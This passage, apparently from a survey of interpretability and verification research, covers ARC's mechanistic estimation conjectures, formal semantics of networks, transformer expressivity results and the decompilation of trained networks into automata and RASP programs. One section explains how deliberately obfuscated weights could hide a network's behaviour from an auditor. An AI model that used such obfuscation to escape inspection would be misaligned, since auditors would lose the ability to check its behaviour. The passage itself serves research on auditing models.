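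The conjecture is bold. Wu and colleagues point out that, if true, it would let us estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play. They assume that we have a record of how both networks were trained.

### Trained weights are not random

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their units are only weakly related. Training creates relationships between units, and these may appear in the high-order cumulants that the method leaves out. The Alignment Research Center does not expect the method to work even for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, because the largest cumulants may be high-order. The center is developing another method for this case, in which the explanation includes tables that describe the network as a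 polynomial. By November 2025 it had made substantial progress but had no complete solution.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues points to the same difficulty. They trained a small network to imitate a random one, using gradients of a mechanistic estimate of the loss instead of examples. The small network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the estimate is less reliable once the weights are no longer random. They suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part selected by training and a random part that the existing methods might still handle, but they have not worked out how to separate the two.

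The evidence from analysing trained networks is discouraging so far. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The Center's researchers think they more or less fully understand networks from the collection with up to 32 parameters, but they failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. An estimator could use an explanation that people don't understand, so this failure does not refute the principle. But an algorithm would have to find explanations for networks billions of times larger, and specialists cannot yet fully explain one with 432 parameters.

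### Finding the explanation

Under the principle, a suitable explanation exists, but a developer may be unable to find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a second version, "train and explain". It conjectures that for every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E that observes the same training run and takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. E records structure as training builds it into the weights. If E took as long as T, the total compute would double, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant, and a factor of 100 would be prohibitive for the largest models.

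In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center describes how developers might use such a system. They would detect structure as it forms during training and convert it into advice for an estimator. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce it, even if the model had never produced a catastrophic output.

An explanation found in this way may be impossible to check afterwards. Suppose that a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high only by luck, so its weights contain no special structure that explains it. The explaining algorithm has access to the search and can report it, but the estimator has to use that report without checking it. The Alignment Research Center accepts this because its conjecture concerns average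 accuracy over observed training runs. Requiring the estimator to check every explanation would multiply its running time by a factor as large as the number of parameters.

### Obfuscated programs

Deliberately obfuscated networks are perhaps the hardest cases for the principle. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. Suppose a network that always returns 1 has been obfuscated until its weights look random. Sampling works just as well on obfuscated code, so a few test runs would strongly suggest an average of 1, whereas an estimator that finds no structure in the weights might give 1/2.

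The Alignment Research Center extends the principle to every program that stops within a million steps, including obfuscated ones, so it has to claim that even these networks have short explanations. For the network that always returns 1, a possible explanation is the original network plus a record of the scrambling. This need not be much longer than the obfuscated version, and repeating the scrambling would confirm it. Whoever did the scrambling has this information, but someone who receives only the finished network may have no feasible way to recover it.

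This is why Wu and colleagues expect to need the training record, or a record of how an adversary chose the weights. The objection is much weaker for a company that has such a record because it trained the model itself, but it remains strong for an auditor who downloads a model from a stranger. Training might also produce something like obfuscation gradually, without passing through a readable version. The explaining algorithm would then have to track every change, and nobody has shown that it could.

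### Inputs without a formula

Every result so far assumes that the inputs follow a known mathematical distribution, usually a Gaussian. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages people send to a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem and see more immediate uses in settings where people can define the inputs exactly, such as board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments.

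Researchers can also replace the formula with measured statistics. In earlier work cited by Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues measured the cumulants of the images in each class of a dataset and used covariance propagation to train small networks, for example on handwritten digits. However, means and covariances leave out most of what matters in a sentence. Researchers could instead have a generative model produce the inputs from random numbers and analyse it together with the network under test. The generative model's weights would then need an explanation too, and the estimate would hold only for the inputs that model produces. If it rarely or never produces anything like the dangerous messages the network will later receive, the estimated probability of failure will be too low, however good the analysis of the weights is.

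### What counts as mechanistic

The third condition requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word that still has no formal definition. Without this condition, the conjecture would be trivially true, because ordinary sampling satisfies the other two. The Alignment Research Center says that a mechanistic estimator deduces the network's average output from its structure and finds the reason for that output. Sampling only shows that some reason exists. As a rule of thumb, the Center suggests checking whether a method avoids random sampling, but admits that this is not entirely correct.

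The fixed set of points from Phase 1 of the contest shows why. That method uses no random numbers, but it still assumes that the network behaves similarly on inputs that weren't tested. The estimator that checks all 1,024 combinations of 10 bits also runs the circuit, but it doesn't need this assumption because the explanation has already established that the other 90 bits don't matter. The important difference is therefore the justification for applying a result to untested inputs, which is hard to express as a formal condition on an algorithm.

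The Center hoped to avoid the problem by using a stronger but purely formal condition, that an estimator's squared error, summed over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, must be finite. Sampling fails this condition because its squared error after N runs is σ²/N, which has an infinite sum. An estimator whose squared error is smaller by even a logarithmic factor can meet it. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does. If it were true, AI systems might have been able to find mechanistic estimators just by searching for methods with a finite total error.

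They found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the proportion of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. About six months into the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. The formal condition was already imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often satisfy it without being mechanistic.

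Hilton and colleagues say that the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they have become only slightly less confident in the principle. Their reading is fair, because the counterexample shows that an estimator cannot always beat sampling, while the principle requires only that it match sampling. Still, the Center has lost its most promising way of turning the principle into a precise mathematical statement that someone could prove or disprove.

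## Does a neural network have a formal meaning, as a program does?

Programmers also need to know what long lists of instructions will do on inputs nobody has tried, and since the 1960s computer scientists have developed a theory of formal semantics to help them. A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what a program means. In the University of Edinburgh's *Formal Programming Language Semantics note 2* (2003), John Longley allows that any mathematical description that correctly predicts what programs do would count as one. But Longley calls it "bad (nay, disgusting)" to define a language by the behaviour of one particular compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), because a semantics should be clear and leave out unnecessary detail. A list of weights predicts a network's behaviour perfectly, but it is neither clear nor free of unnecessary detail.

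### Three styles of semantics

The two-line program below computes the same function as the second hidden unit in the XOR network. In the program, s is the sum of the two inputs, and := stores the value on its right under the name on its left.

z := s − 1

h := max(z, 0)

Courses on the subject, such as Harvard's *Intro to semantics*, distinguish three main ways to define what such a program means.

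Operational semantics describes the steps an idealised machine takes. If s is 1.5, the machine stores 0.5 in z and then 0.5 in h. If s is 0.4, it stores −0.6 in z and then 0 in h.

Denotational semantics treats each line as a function from the contents of memory before the line runs to the contents after it. The first line turns memory (s, z, h) into (s, s − 1, h), and the second turns (s, z, h) into (s, z, max(z, 0)). The meaning of the program is the composition of the two functions, which turns (s, z, h) into (s, s − 1, max(s − 1, 0)). This definition is compositional, because the meaning of the whole depends only on the meanings of the parts.

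Axiomatic semantics describes what holds before and after. In the notation of the computer scientist Tony Hoare, conditions go in braces:

{0 ≤ s ≤ 2} z := s − 1 {−1 ≤ z ≤ 1} h := max(z, 0) {0 ≤ h ≤ 1}

If s lies between 0 and 2 at the start, h lies between 0 and 1 at the end. The condition in the middle lets us check each line separately.

This lets programmers reason locally, since the meaning of one part contains everything that the rest of the program could depend on. They can also check whether two programs are equivalent. Mennicke, in *Concurrency Theory*, uses the example z := x; x := y; y := z, which exchanges x and y. A compiler might replace this with a single swap instruction, but the original also leaves a copy of y's final value in z, so the replacement is safe only if no later line reads z. Programmers can also prove things about inputs, or even programs, that nobody has seen.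 Longley mentions a proof that no Standard ML program can produce a type error while running.

### The meaning every network already has

The composition of layers that defines a network's function is also a denotation, and Bollig writes it as ⟦N⟧. For the small network that returns the larger of its two inputs, the hidden layer turns (x₁, x₂) into

(ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(−x₂))

and the output layer turns (a, b, c) into a + b − c. Composing them gives

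⟦N⟧(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, which leaves the short formula for the maximum used earlier, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Bollig's other network, which has the same structure but less convenient weights, has the denotation

0.24 ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

This is just as exact and compositional, but no terms cancel, so the formula is only the list of weights in another notation. For a network with a billion parameters, it would contain about a billion numbers.

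So every network has a formal meaning, but that meaning is useful only if its parts mean something that a person or a checking program can reason with. The XOR network has a useful meaning if its inputs are always 0 or 1. Its first hidden unit then counts the inputs that are 1, its second is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is the first minus twice the second.

A checking program can sometimes work without meanings of this kind. Every verification problem discussed earlier amounts to a pair of Hoare's conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs, and abstract interpretation automatically fills in the conditions between the layers. For a layer of 256 units, such a condition describes a region in 256 dimensions. The condition may be enough to prove a bound, but few people would learn much from reading it.

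### Source code, binaries and weights

Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, argues that neural networks and ordinary programs run in much the same way, as long sequences of arithmetic and logical steps, but differ in how people write, understand and verify them. A programmer chose every line of an ordinary program, so somebody once knew why it is there. To find out why a weight has its value, we would have to retrace the whole of training. Petricek also cites the number of paths along which data can flow, which grows exponentially with depth. In a network with 256 units per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of paths by 256.

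Much of what makes source code readable lies outside its formal semantics. Renaming the variable "speed" to "q7" throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, but it removes the reader's best clue to what the variable is for. Types and the division into modules also record the author's intentions. Nobody wrote a network's weights to be read, and they come with no such clues. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how software engineers go from goals to source code to a compiled binary, whereas training goes straight from the goal to the parameters.

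It is therefore fairer to compare weights with a stripped binary, the machine instructions that remain once the names and comments have gone. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, develops this comparison:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
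| Variable | Unit, or direction in the activations |

Reverse engineers who study binaries have to work out which parts of memory form a variable and what each variable represents. They often succeed, even with programs as large as operating systems. They can't test every possible input, but they don't need to, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. Olah argues that a neural network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour on every input, and that finding the network's variables is the central task.

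Networks are in some ways harder to understand than this comparison suggests. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing, because programmers and hardware both work better that way, whereas many units in a network respond to several unrelated things. A stripped binary also keeps traces of the source code's structure, such as its loops and functions. An obfuscated binary is closer to a network in this respect, but it was still made from a readable program. Having the source code does not guarantee understanding, however, since by Rice's theorem no algorithm can answer every question about what programs do.

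Some networks are programs in the full sense, because people can build a network from a program. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) describes a procedure that replaces each gate in a circuit with a small ReLU network. For inputs of 0 and 1, for example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "and", and 1 − x computes "not". The resulting network has roughly as many units as the circuit has gates, and on a digital computer it gives exactly the same results as the circuit. Each part of the network means whatever the corresponding gate meant. But the procedure only converts circuits to networks, so it doesn't help with weights that came from training.

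### Transformers and logic

Theorists have found translations in both directions for some idealised transformers. Their results concern formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all strings in which every opening bracket has a closing one. A network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, study transformers with hard attention, in which each position takes information from the single highest-scoring position instead of a weighted average. Masking limits each position to those on one side of it, usually the earlier ones. Star-free languages are those we can define from single symbols using "or", "not" and joining strings end to end, without a repeat operation. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language,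 because they are the nonempty strings that do not start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The set of strings made of an even number of a's is not star-free.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which software engineers use to specify how systems behave over time, can define exactly these languages. An LTL formula for the ab strings requires that the last symbol is b, every b comes directly after an a, and every a comes directly after a b unless it is at the start.

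The proof uses a small programming language called Boolean RASP, whose operations mirror those of hard attention. Yang and colleagues translate its programs into masked hard-attention transformers and back. They can translate a transformer into a program because the numbers inside it come from a finite set, however long the input. The program can therefore encode each one with a fixed number of true-or-false values. So every masked hard-attention transformer has an exact meaning in a well-understood logic.

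Which strings the network can recognise depends on the details of its design. If positions can also attend to themselves, as they can in standard transformers, the network can no longer tell a symbol from two copies of it in a row, so it can no longer recognise the ab strings. The table gives other cases. AC⁰ and TC⁰ are classes of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. AC⁰ circuits use "and", "or" and "not" gates, and TC⁰ circuits also have gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on.

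| Idealised transformer | Languages it can recognise |
|---|---|
| Masked hard attention | exactly the star-free ones |
| Masked hard attention, with positions marked by repeating waves | exactly the regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognise) in AC⁰ |
| Softmax attention, fixed number of bits per number | exactly those of LTL restricted to "at some earlier position" |
| Softmax attention, slightly more bits for longer inputs | only languages in TC⁰ |

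*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) cites Li and Cotterell for the third of these results, and finds the matching logic for transformers in which each position attends only to the nearest positions before it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the last result. It also has a logical counterpart, since TC⁰ corresponds to a logic that can express "for most positions". Some of the proofs depend on how computers store numbers. For instance, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) uses the fact that very small numbers round to zero.

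### How long the translation is

A translation into logic is useful only if the result is short enough to work with. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) that is at most exponentially larger, and that for some transformers even the shortest such formula is close to that size. The smallest equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads a string once and has a fixed number of states, can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

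The examples are transformers that accept only the full record of a machine counting through every binary number with 2ⁿ digits. Such a transformer can be small because it only has to check that each step follows from the one before. But the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, and any automaton that accepts at least one string must accept one no longer than its number of states. For n = 8, an automaton that accepts the same strings as the transformer therefore needs more than 10⁷⁷ states.

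This also makes it hard to check whether two transformers are equivalent. Fast algorithms exist for comparing deterministic automata, but under standard assumptions any algorithm for comparing hard-attention transformers takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The proof relies on transformers that handle enormous counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such compact solutions. They also leave open how compact transformers with softmax attention can be.

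*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* describes how to approximate a one-layer softmax transformer by an automaton with numerical weights. This is useful because standard algorithms can combine, compare and shrink automata. The method first rewrites attention as a recurrent network that keeps running totals. It then runs this network on every combination of a short beginning and a short ending, and extracts an automaton from the table of outputs. However, the running totals depend on the last token, which a network reading from left to right has not reached yet, so it would need separate totals for every token that might come last. The table is also impractically large, with about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens.

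### What an architecture can do and what a model does

The expressivity theorems describe the set of functions that an architecture can compute with some choice of weights. An upper bound shows that no choice of weights computes a given function, and a lower bound shows that at least one does. Neither identifies the function that a particular trained model computes. The theorems also concern strings of any length, but a model with a maximum text length accepts only finitely many. Every finite set of strings is star-free, so the model's language is star-free whatever its weights, which makes the classification uninformative.

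*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against what trained transformers learn. The study trained small transformers on a range of tasks and counted a task as learnable if a model reached 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at the largest size. The best theory correctly predicted the results in 16 of 19 task settings. It uses a variant of RASP that can count earlier positions but cannot look something up by its content, and it wrongly predicts that transformers cannot find the last occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it.

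Theories of what transformers can compute have erred in both directions as predictions of what they learn. Theories based on hard attention imply that no transformer can tell whether most of its input symbols are 1, but trained transformers learned to do this, even on inputs eight times as long as any in training. Some softmax transformers can compute whether the number of 1s is odd, but training did not find one. Even on the shortest inputs, with 65,536 training examples, the models got only 50% to 59% of their training data right.

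The clearest case is a task about matching brackets nested to any depth. Altabaa and colleagues trained 27 transformer designs on short strings, five times each from different random starts. Only one run of one design still worked at eight times the training length. Any theorem about that design's architecture applies equally to all five of its runs, even though only one of them learned weights that work at that length.

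Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, all five failed to recognise majorities in long inputs, which the small transformers had learned to do. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks. These theorems don't apply to GPT-5 when it reasons this way, because they cover only a single pass through the network. A transformer that can write and reread intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation.

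### Is there anything shorter than the weights?

Olah regards a network as a program in an unfamiliar language that people can learn to read. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. The main objection is that much of what networks compute may have no such specification shorter than the weights.

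*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) bases the objection on the definition of an algorithm, which should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out. The full list of a network's matrices describes its computation but is not succinct or intelligible, and some networks may have no description that is. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that a growing number of computer scientists equate understanding with compression, and notes that any model that predicts text well can be used to compress it. If training has already compressed the data into the weights, an explanation may have little regularity left to exploit.

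Taken literally, though, the objection is wrong about some networks. If a Go network has learned only by playing against itself, the rules of Go, the training code and the random seed determine its weights and take up far less space than the weights do. But this short description doesn't explain the network's moves, because the only known way to get a move from it is to repeat the training. A useful description therefore has to be short and also let people work out what the network will do.

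The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Automata equivalent to the counting transformers must be extremely large, but one sentence of ordinary English can describe what these transformers accept. A proof that a network has no short description in one language therefore doesn't rule out a short description in another.

Lillicrap and Kording think the rules for playing Go well are heavy-tailed, so that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still matter a great deal. In such a domain, a short program in any language would capture only part of what the network does and play noticeably worse. They also suggest that a good enough intermediate language would let people write a strong Go or image-recognition network directly, without training it. If people could express the network as a circuit, the procedure of Kratsios and colleagues would supply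 the weights.

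## Can a readable program be recovered from trained weights?

Researchers have decompiled some trained networks into short, readable programs, but these networks were small and each did one well-defined task. Most of them read strings of symbols. Theorists had already worked out which simple languages can describe such networks, so the researchers knew what kind of program to look for.

### Automata from recurrent networks

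A recurrent network updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol it reads. A finite automaton has only a fixed number of states, so people can draw a small one and check it by hand. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, to recover automata from trained networks.

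L* learns by asking a teacher whether strings belong to a language. Suppose the language contains every string of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. L* finds that the empty string belongs and that 1 does not, so it needs at least two states. It then finds that 0 and 11 behave like the empty string, while 10 behaves like 1. Two states account for these answers, so it proposes a two-state automaton. The teacher must then accept the automaton or supply a string that it classifies incorrectly.

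Here the trained network is the teacher. Running the network on a string shows whether it accepts that string, but no practical method can check a proposed automaton against the network on infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues approximate this step. They divide the network's possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. They then explore both automata together until they find a disagreement, and run the network to see which automaton is wrong. If it is the learner's, they have a counterexample. If it is the rough one, its regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them in two.

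The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. For networks that had learned random languages with ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings of 1,000 symbols.

Balanced brackets are harder because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. The learner gained roughly one level of nesting from each counterexample and reached a depth of eight. When the counterexamples came from random testing instead, it reached only two or three. The method also found a string with unbalanced brackets that one network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

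The method failed on a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses. The network made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the method quickly revealed that it also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. The learner's automaton grew to 134 states, did little better than chance on the training strings, and was still changing when time ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network does. They had similar trouble with other networks that had not really learned their language. Even when the method finishes normally, it shows only that the two automata agree, which does not prove that either matches the network.

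### RASP and Tracr

Automata suit transformers less well, because transformers do not carry a single state from one symbol to the next. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), the same three researchers designed a programming language for transformers called RASP. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. Some operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. Others move information between positions, as attention does. "Select" determines which positions each position draws information from, and "aggregate" averages a variable over them.

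This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input xacx, is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line averages is_x over each position and everything before it, so frac is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program also shows that a transformer needs an MLP to calculate is_x and then an attention head to average it. *Thinking Like Transformers* trained transformers on several tasks and found that RASP programs helped predict how many layers and heads each task needed.

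*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head and arranges these in layers. The transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and the compiler gives every variable its own places in that list. For the program above, the list has 14 numbers, of which 12 describe the input and two hold is_x and frac. The compiler is mainly meant for testing interpretability methods on networks whose workings are already known.

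Compiling a program into weights is easier than recovering one from them, because the compiler can choose tidy weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP programs from the weights Tracr compiles. It reproduced over 30% of test programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced computed the right function. But ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep its variables separate. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in shared space.

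### Rewriting a trained transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) train small transformers in the ordinary way, using the same design as GPT-2. They rewrite each one as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, and then remove as much of the program as they can.

The rewriting works because a transformer builds its lists of numbers by addition. At the start, the list for each position is the sum of one list that depends on the token and another that depends on the position. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it expands like (a + b)(c + d). The four terms compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. In D-RASP, each term becomes a select line with its own table of scores. The rows and columns of these tables stand for tokens or positions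 rather than the network's internal dimensions, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attracts attention from another. Most translations into logic lack this advantage because they produce a separate formula for each internal dimension.

Layer normalisation complicates translating a transformer into a D-RASP program because it divides each list by that list's own standard deviation, which varies from input to input. Huang and colleagues assume that dividing by a constant instead would leave the network's outputs unchanged. They prove that if this holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. They cite research in which language models satisfied the assumption approximately after some fine-tuning, with little loss of performance.

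With four attention heads per layer, the exact program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Each head makes its own version of every existing variable, so the four heads in a layer multiply the number of variables by five. The method also tries to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable, which doubles the number. The two starting variables therefore become 20 after one layer, 200 after two and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables that enter its layer. The fourth layer receives 2,000 variables, so its heads need 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, select lines.

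### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues find out which lines of the program matter by attaching an adjustable switch to each part and replacing the parts that are switched off with constants. They train the switches to turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the predictions the same. They prune groups of lines before writing them out in full, so they never have to handle all 16 million lines at once.

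They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the tokens are equal" or "the position just before this one". If nothing in the library fits, they look for a table with few nonzero entries, or inspect the function by hand.

A program counts as faithful if it matches the transformer on at least 90% of test inputs. They match on an input only if they agree on every prediction that was scored during training. The researchers choose the shortest faithful program.

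The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent token in a string shrink to the same three lines. The first line calculates how often each token appears, the second uses these frequencies as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities.

### A program for copying

Another task was to copy a list in which no token repeats. Slightly simplified, the recovered program is

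```
s1 = select(k=pos, q=pos, k == q-1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(k=a1, q=token, k == q)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
prediction = softmax(a2 + bias)
```

where q refers to the current position and k to a position it might look at. The first two lines store the preceding token at every position. The next two search for a position whose preceding token is the current token, and read off the token found there.

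Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the transformer has copied the first two numbers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| Preceding token (a1) | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token is 23, at position 8. Only position 4 has 23 as its preceding token, so the program correctly outputs the token at position 4, which is 6. Special rules, omitted here, start the copying after the separator, and the bias produces an end marker when nothing is left to copy. If 23 appeared twice in the list, the search would find two positions and average their tokens, so the program only works on lists without repeats.

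Interpretability researchers already knew this two-step lookup as an induction head, and theorists had guessed that transformers copy this way. The method found the lookup automatically, though its library already contained both comparisons that the lookup uses.

A program for brackets nested at most four deep uses averaging to calculate the frequencies of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker appears exactly once, so its frequency is 1 divided by the length and can serve as a unit. The program allows another opening bracket only if the frequency of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four of these units. This rule is correct for strings of any length.

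### Which models decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on the longer inputs. In the table, a task counts as generalising if that model was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Tasks | Generalised | Decompiled, of those that generalised | Decompiled, of those that did not |
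|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | 8 of 11 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 14 of 17 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying with repeats, addition, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. In the five languages where the networks generalised but decompilation failed, they relied on layer normalisation that a constant could not replace.

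These results support the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a language like restricted RASP solves the task. The conjecture is linked to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which introduced this version of RASP. The results also fit the findings on recurrent networks, where no small automaton described the email network because it had not learned the rule.

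Generalising and decompiling are less closely linked than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight successful algorithms. For one task, two models decompiled although none of the ten generalised. For another, all ten generalised but only seven decompiled. Models that fail on long inputs are also harder to decompile under this test, because the program has to reproduce their mistakes. Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer inputs, and tried to match them only up to length 50. Three then decompiled. The other three did not, so a model can be right almost every time without containing a short program that this method can find.

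This is a problem for auditors, because the models that behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs are the ones that most need explaining. The 90% criterion is another problem. The original rewriting is exact if the assumption holds, but the evidence for the pruned program is an average over a sample. The program may be wrong on one input in ten, and those inputs could include the ones that produce the rare behaviour an auditor is looking for.

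### Weighted automata from transformers

An automaton with numerical weights would be easier to check than a D-RASP program, because there are standard algorithms for comparing such automata. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* derives one from a table of the transformer's outputs, with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. An exact automaton needs as many states as the table's rank, which is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others.

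If a network counts the x's in a string, each entry is the count in the beginning plus the count in the ending, so the table has rank 2 and two states are enough. But if the network calculates the fraction of x's, as the three-line RASP program does, the rank is infinite. Take beginnings of length i that contain a single x, and endings of length j that contain none. The entries are 1/(i + j), and longer beginnings always give new rows that are not weighted sums of the earlier ones. So no finite automaton of this kind can exactly reproduce even one attention head that takes a plain average.

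The construction gets around this by setting a maximum length and keeping only the strongest patterns in the table, so the result is an approximation. The construction also covers only one layer, and the paper does not try it on real transformers because the table is too large.

### Training networks to be readable

Developers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest entries in each table of weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

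The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A task's circuit is the smallest set of parts found that could do the task while every other part stayed fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on the training text.

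The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines whether the model closes with a single or double mark. The units and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections are unrelated to this task.

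Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, because a long list dilutes the average. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The D-RASP program for brackets also takes an average, but avoids the mistake by comparing the average with the frequency of the start marker.

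A successful prediction like this is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the models' nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in a dense language model with 70 million parameters.

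Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays the same, making more of them zero makes the model less capable. Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider the method infeasible for the most capable models. They have instead tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

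*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) studies much smaller networks but proves that the recovered formula is correct. The networks answer questions about family trees and graphs, and the paper calculates bounds guaranteed to contain the output in every possible case. One network's output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a recorded father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. The sign gives the answer, so the network computes "has a father" correctly for families of any size, at least in exact arithmetic.

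The proof succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks. On a supporting task, recognising sisters, six of ten networks made no errors on held-out data, but the checker could prove only one of them correct. The method can only check a network against a formula already known to be right, and nobody has such a formula for most of what a language model does.

### Circuits and programs in language models

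As of late 2026, nobody has recovered a program for a whole language model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple one exists, because language models learn from such varied text, but they think a model might contain small programs for particular tasks. Induction heads in real language models are some evidence for this, since they do the same two-step lookup as the copying program.

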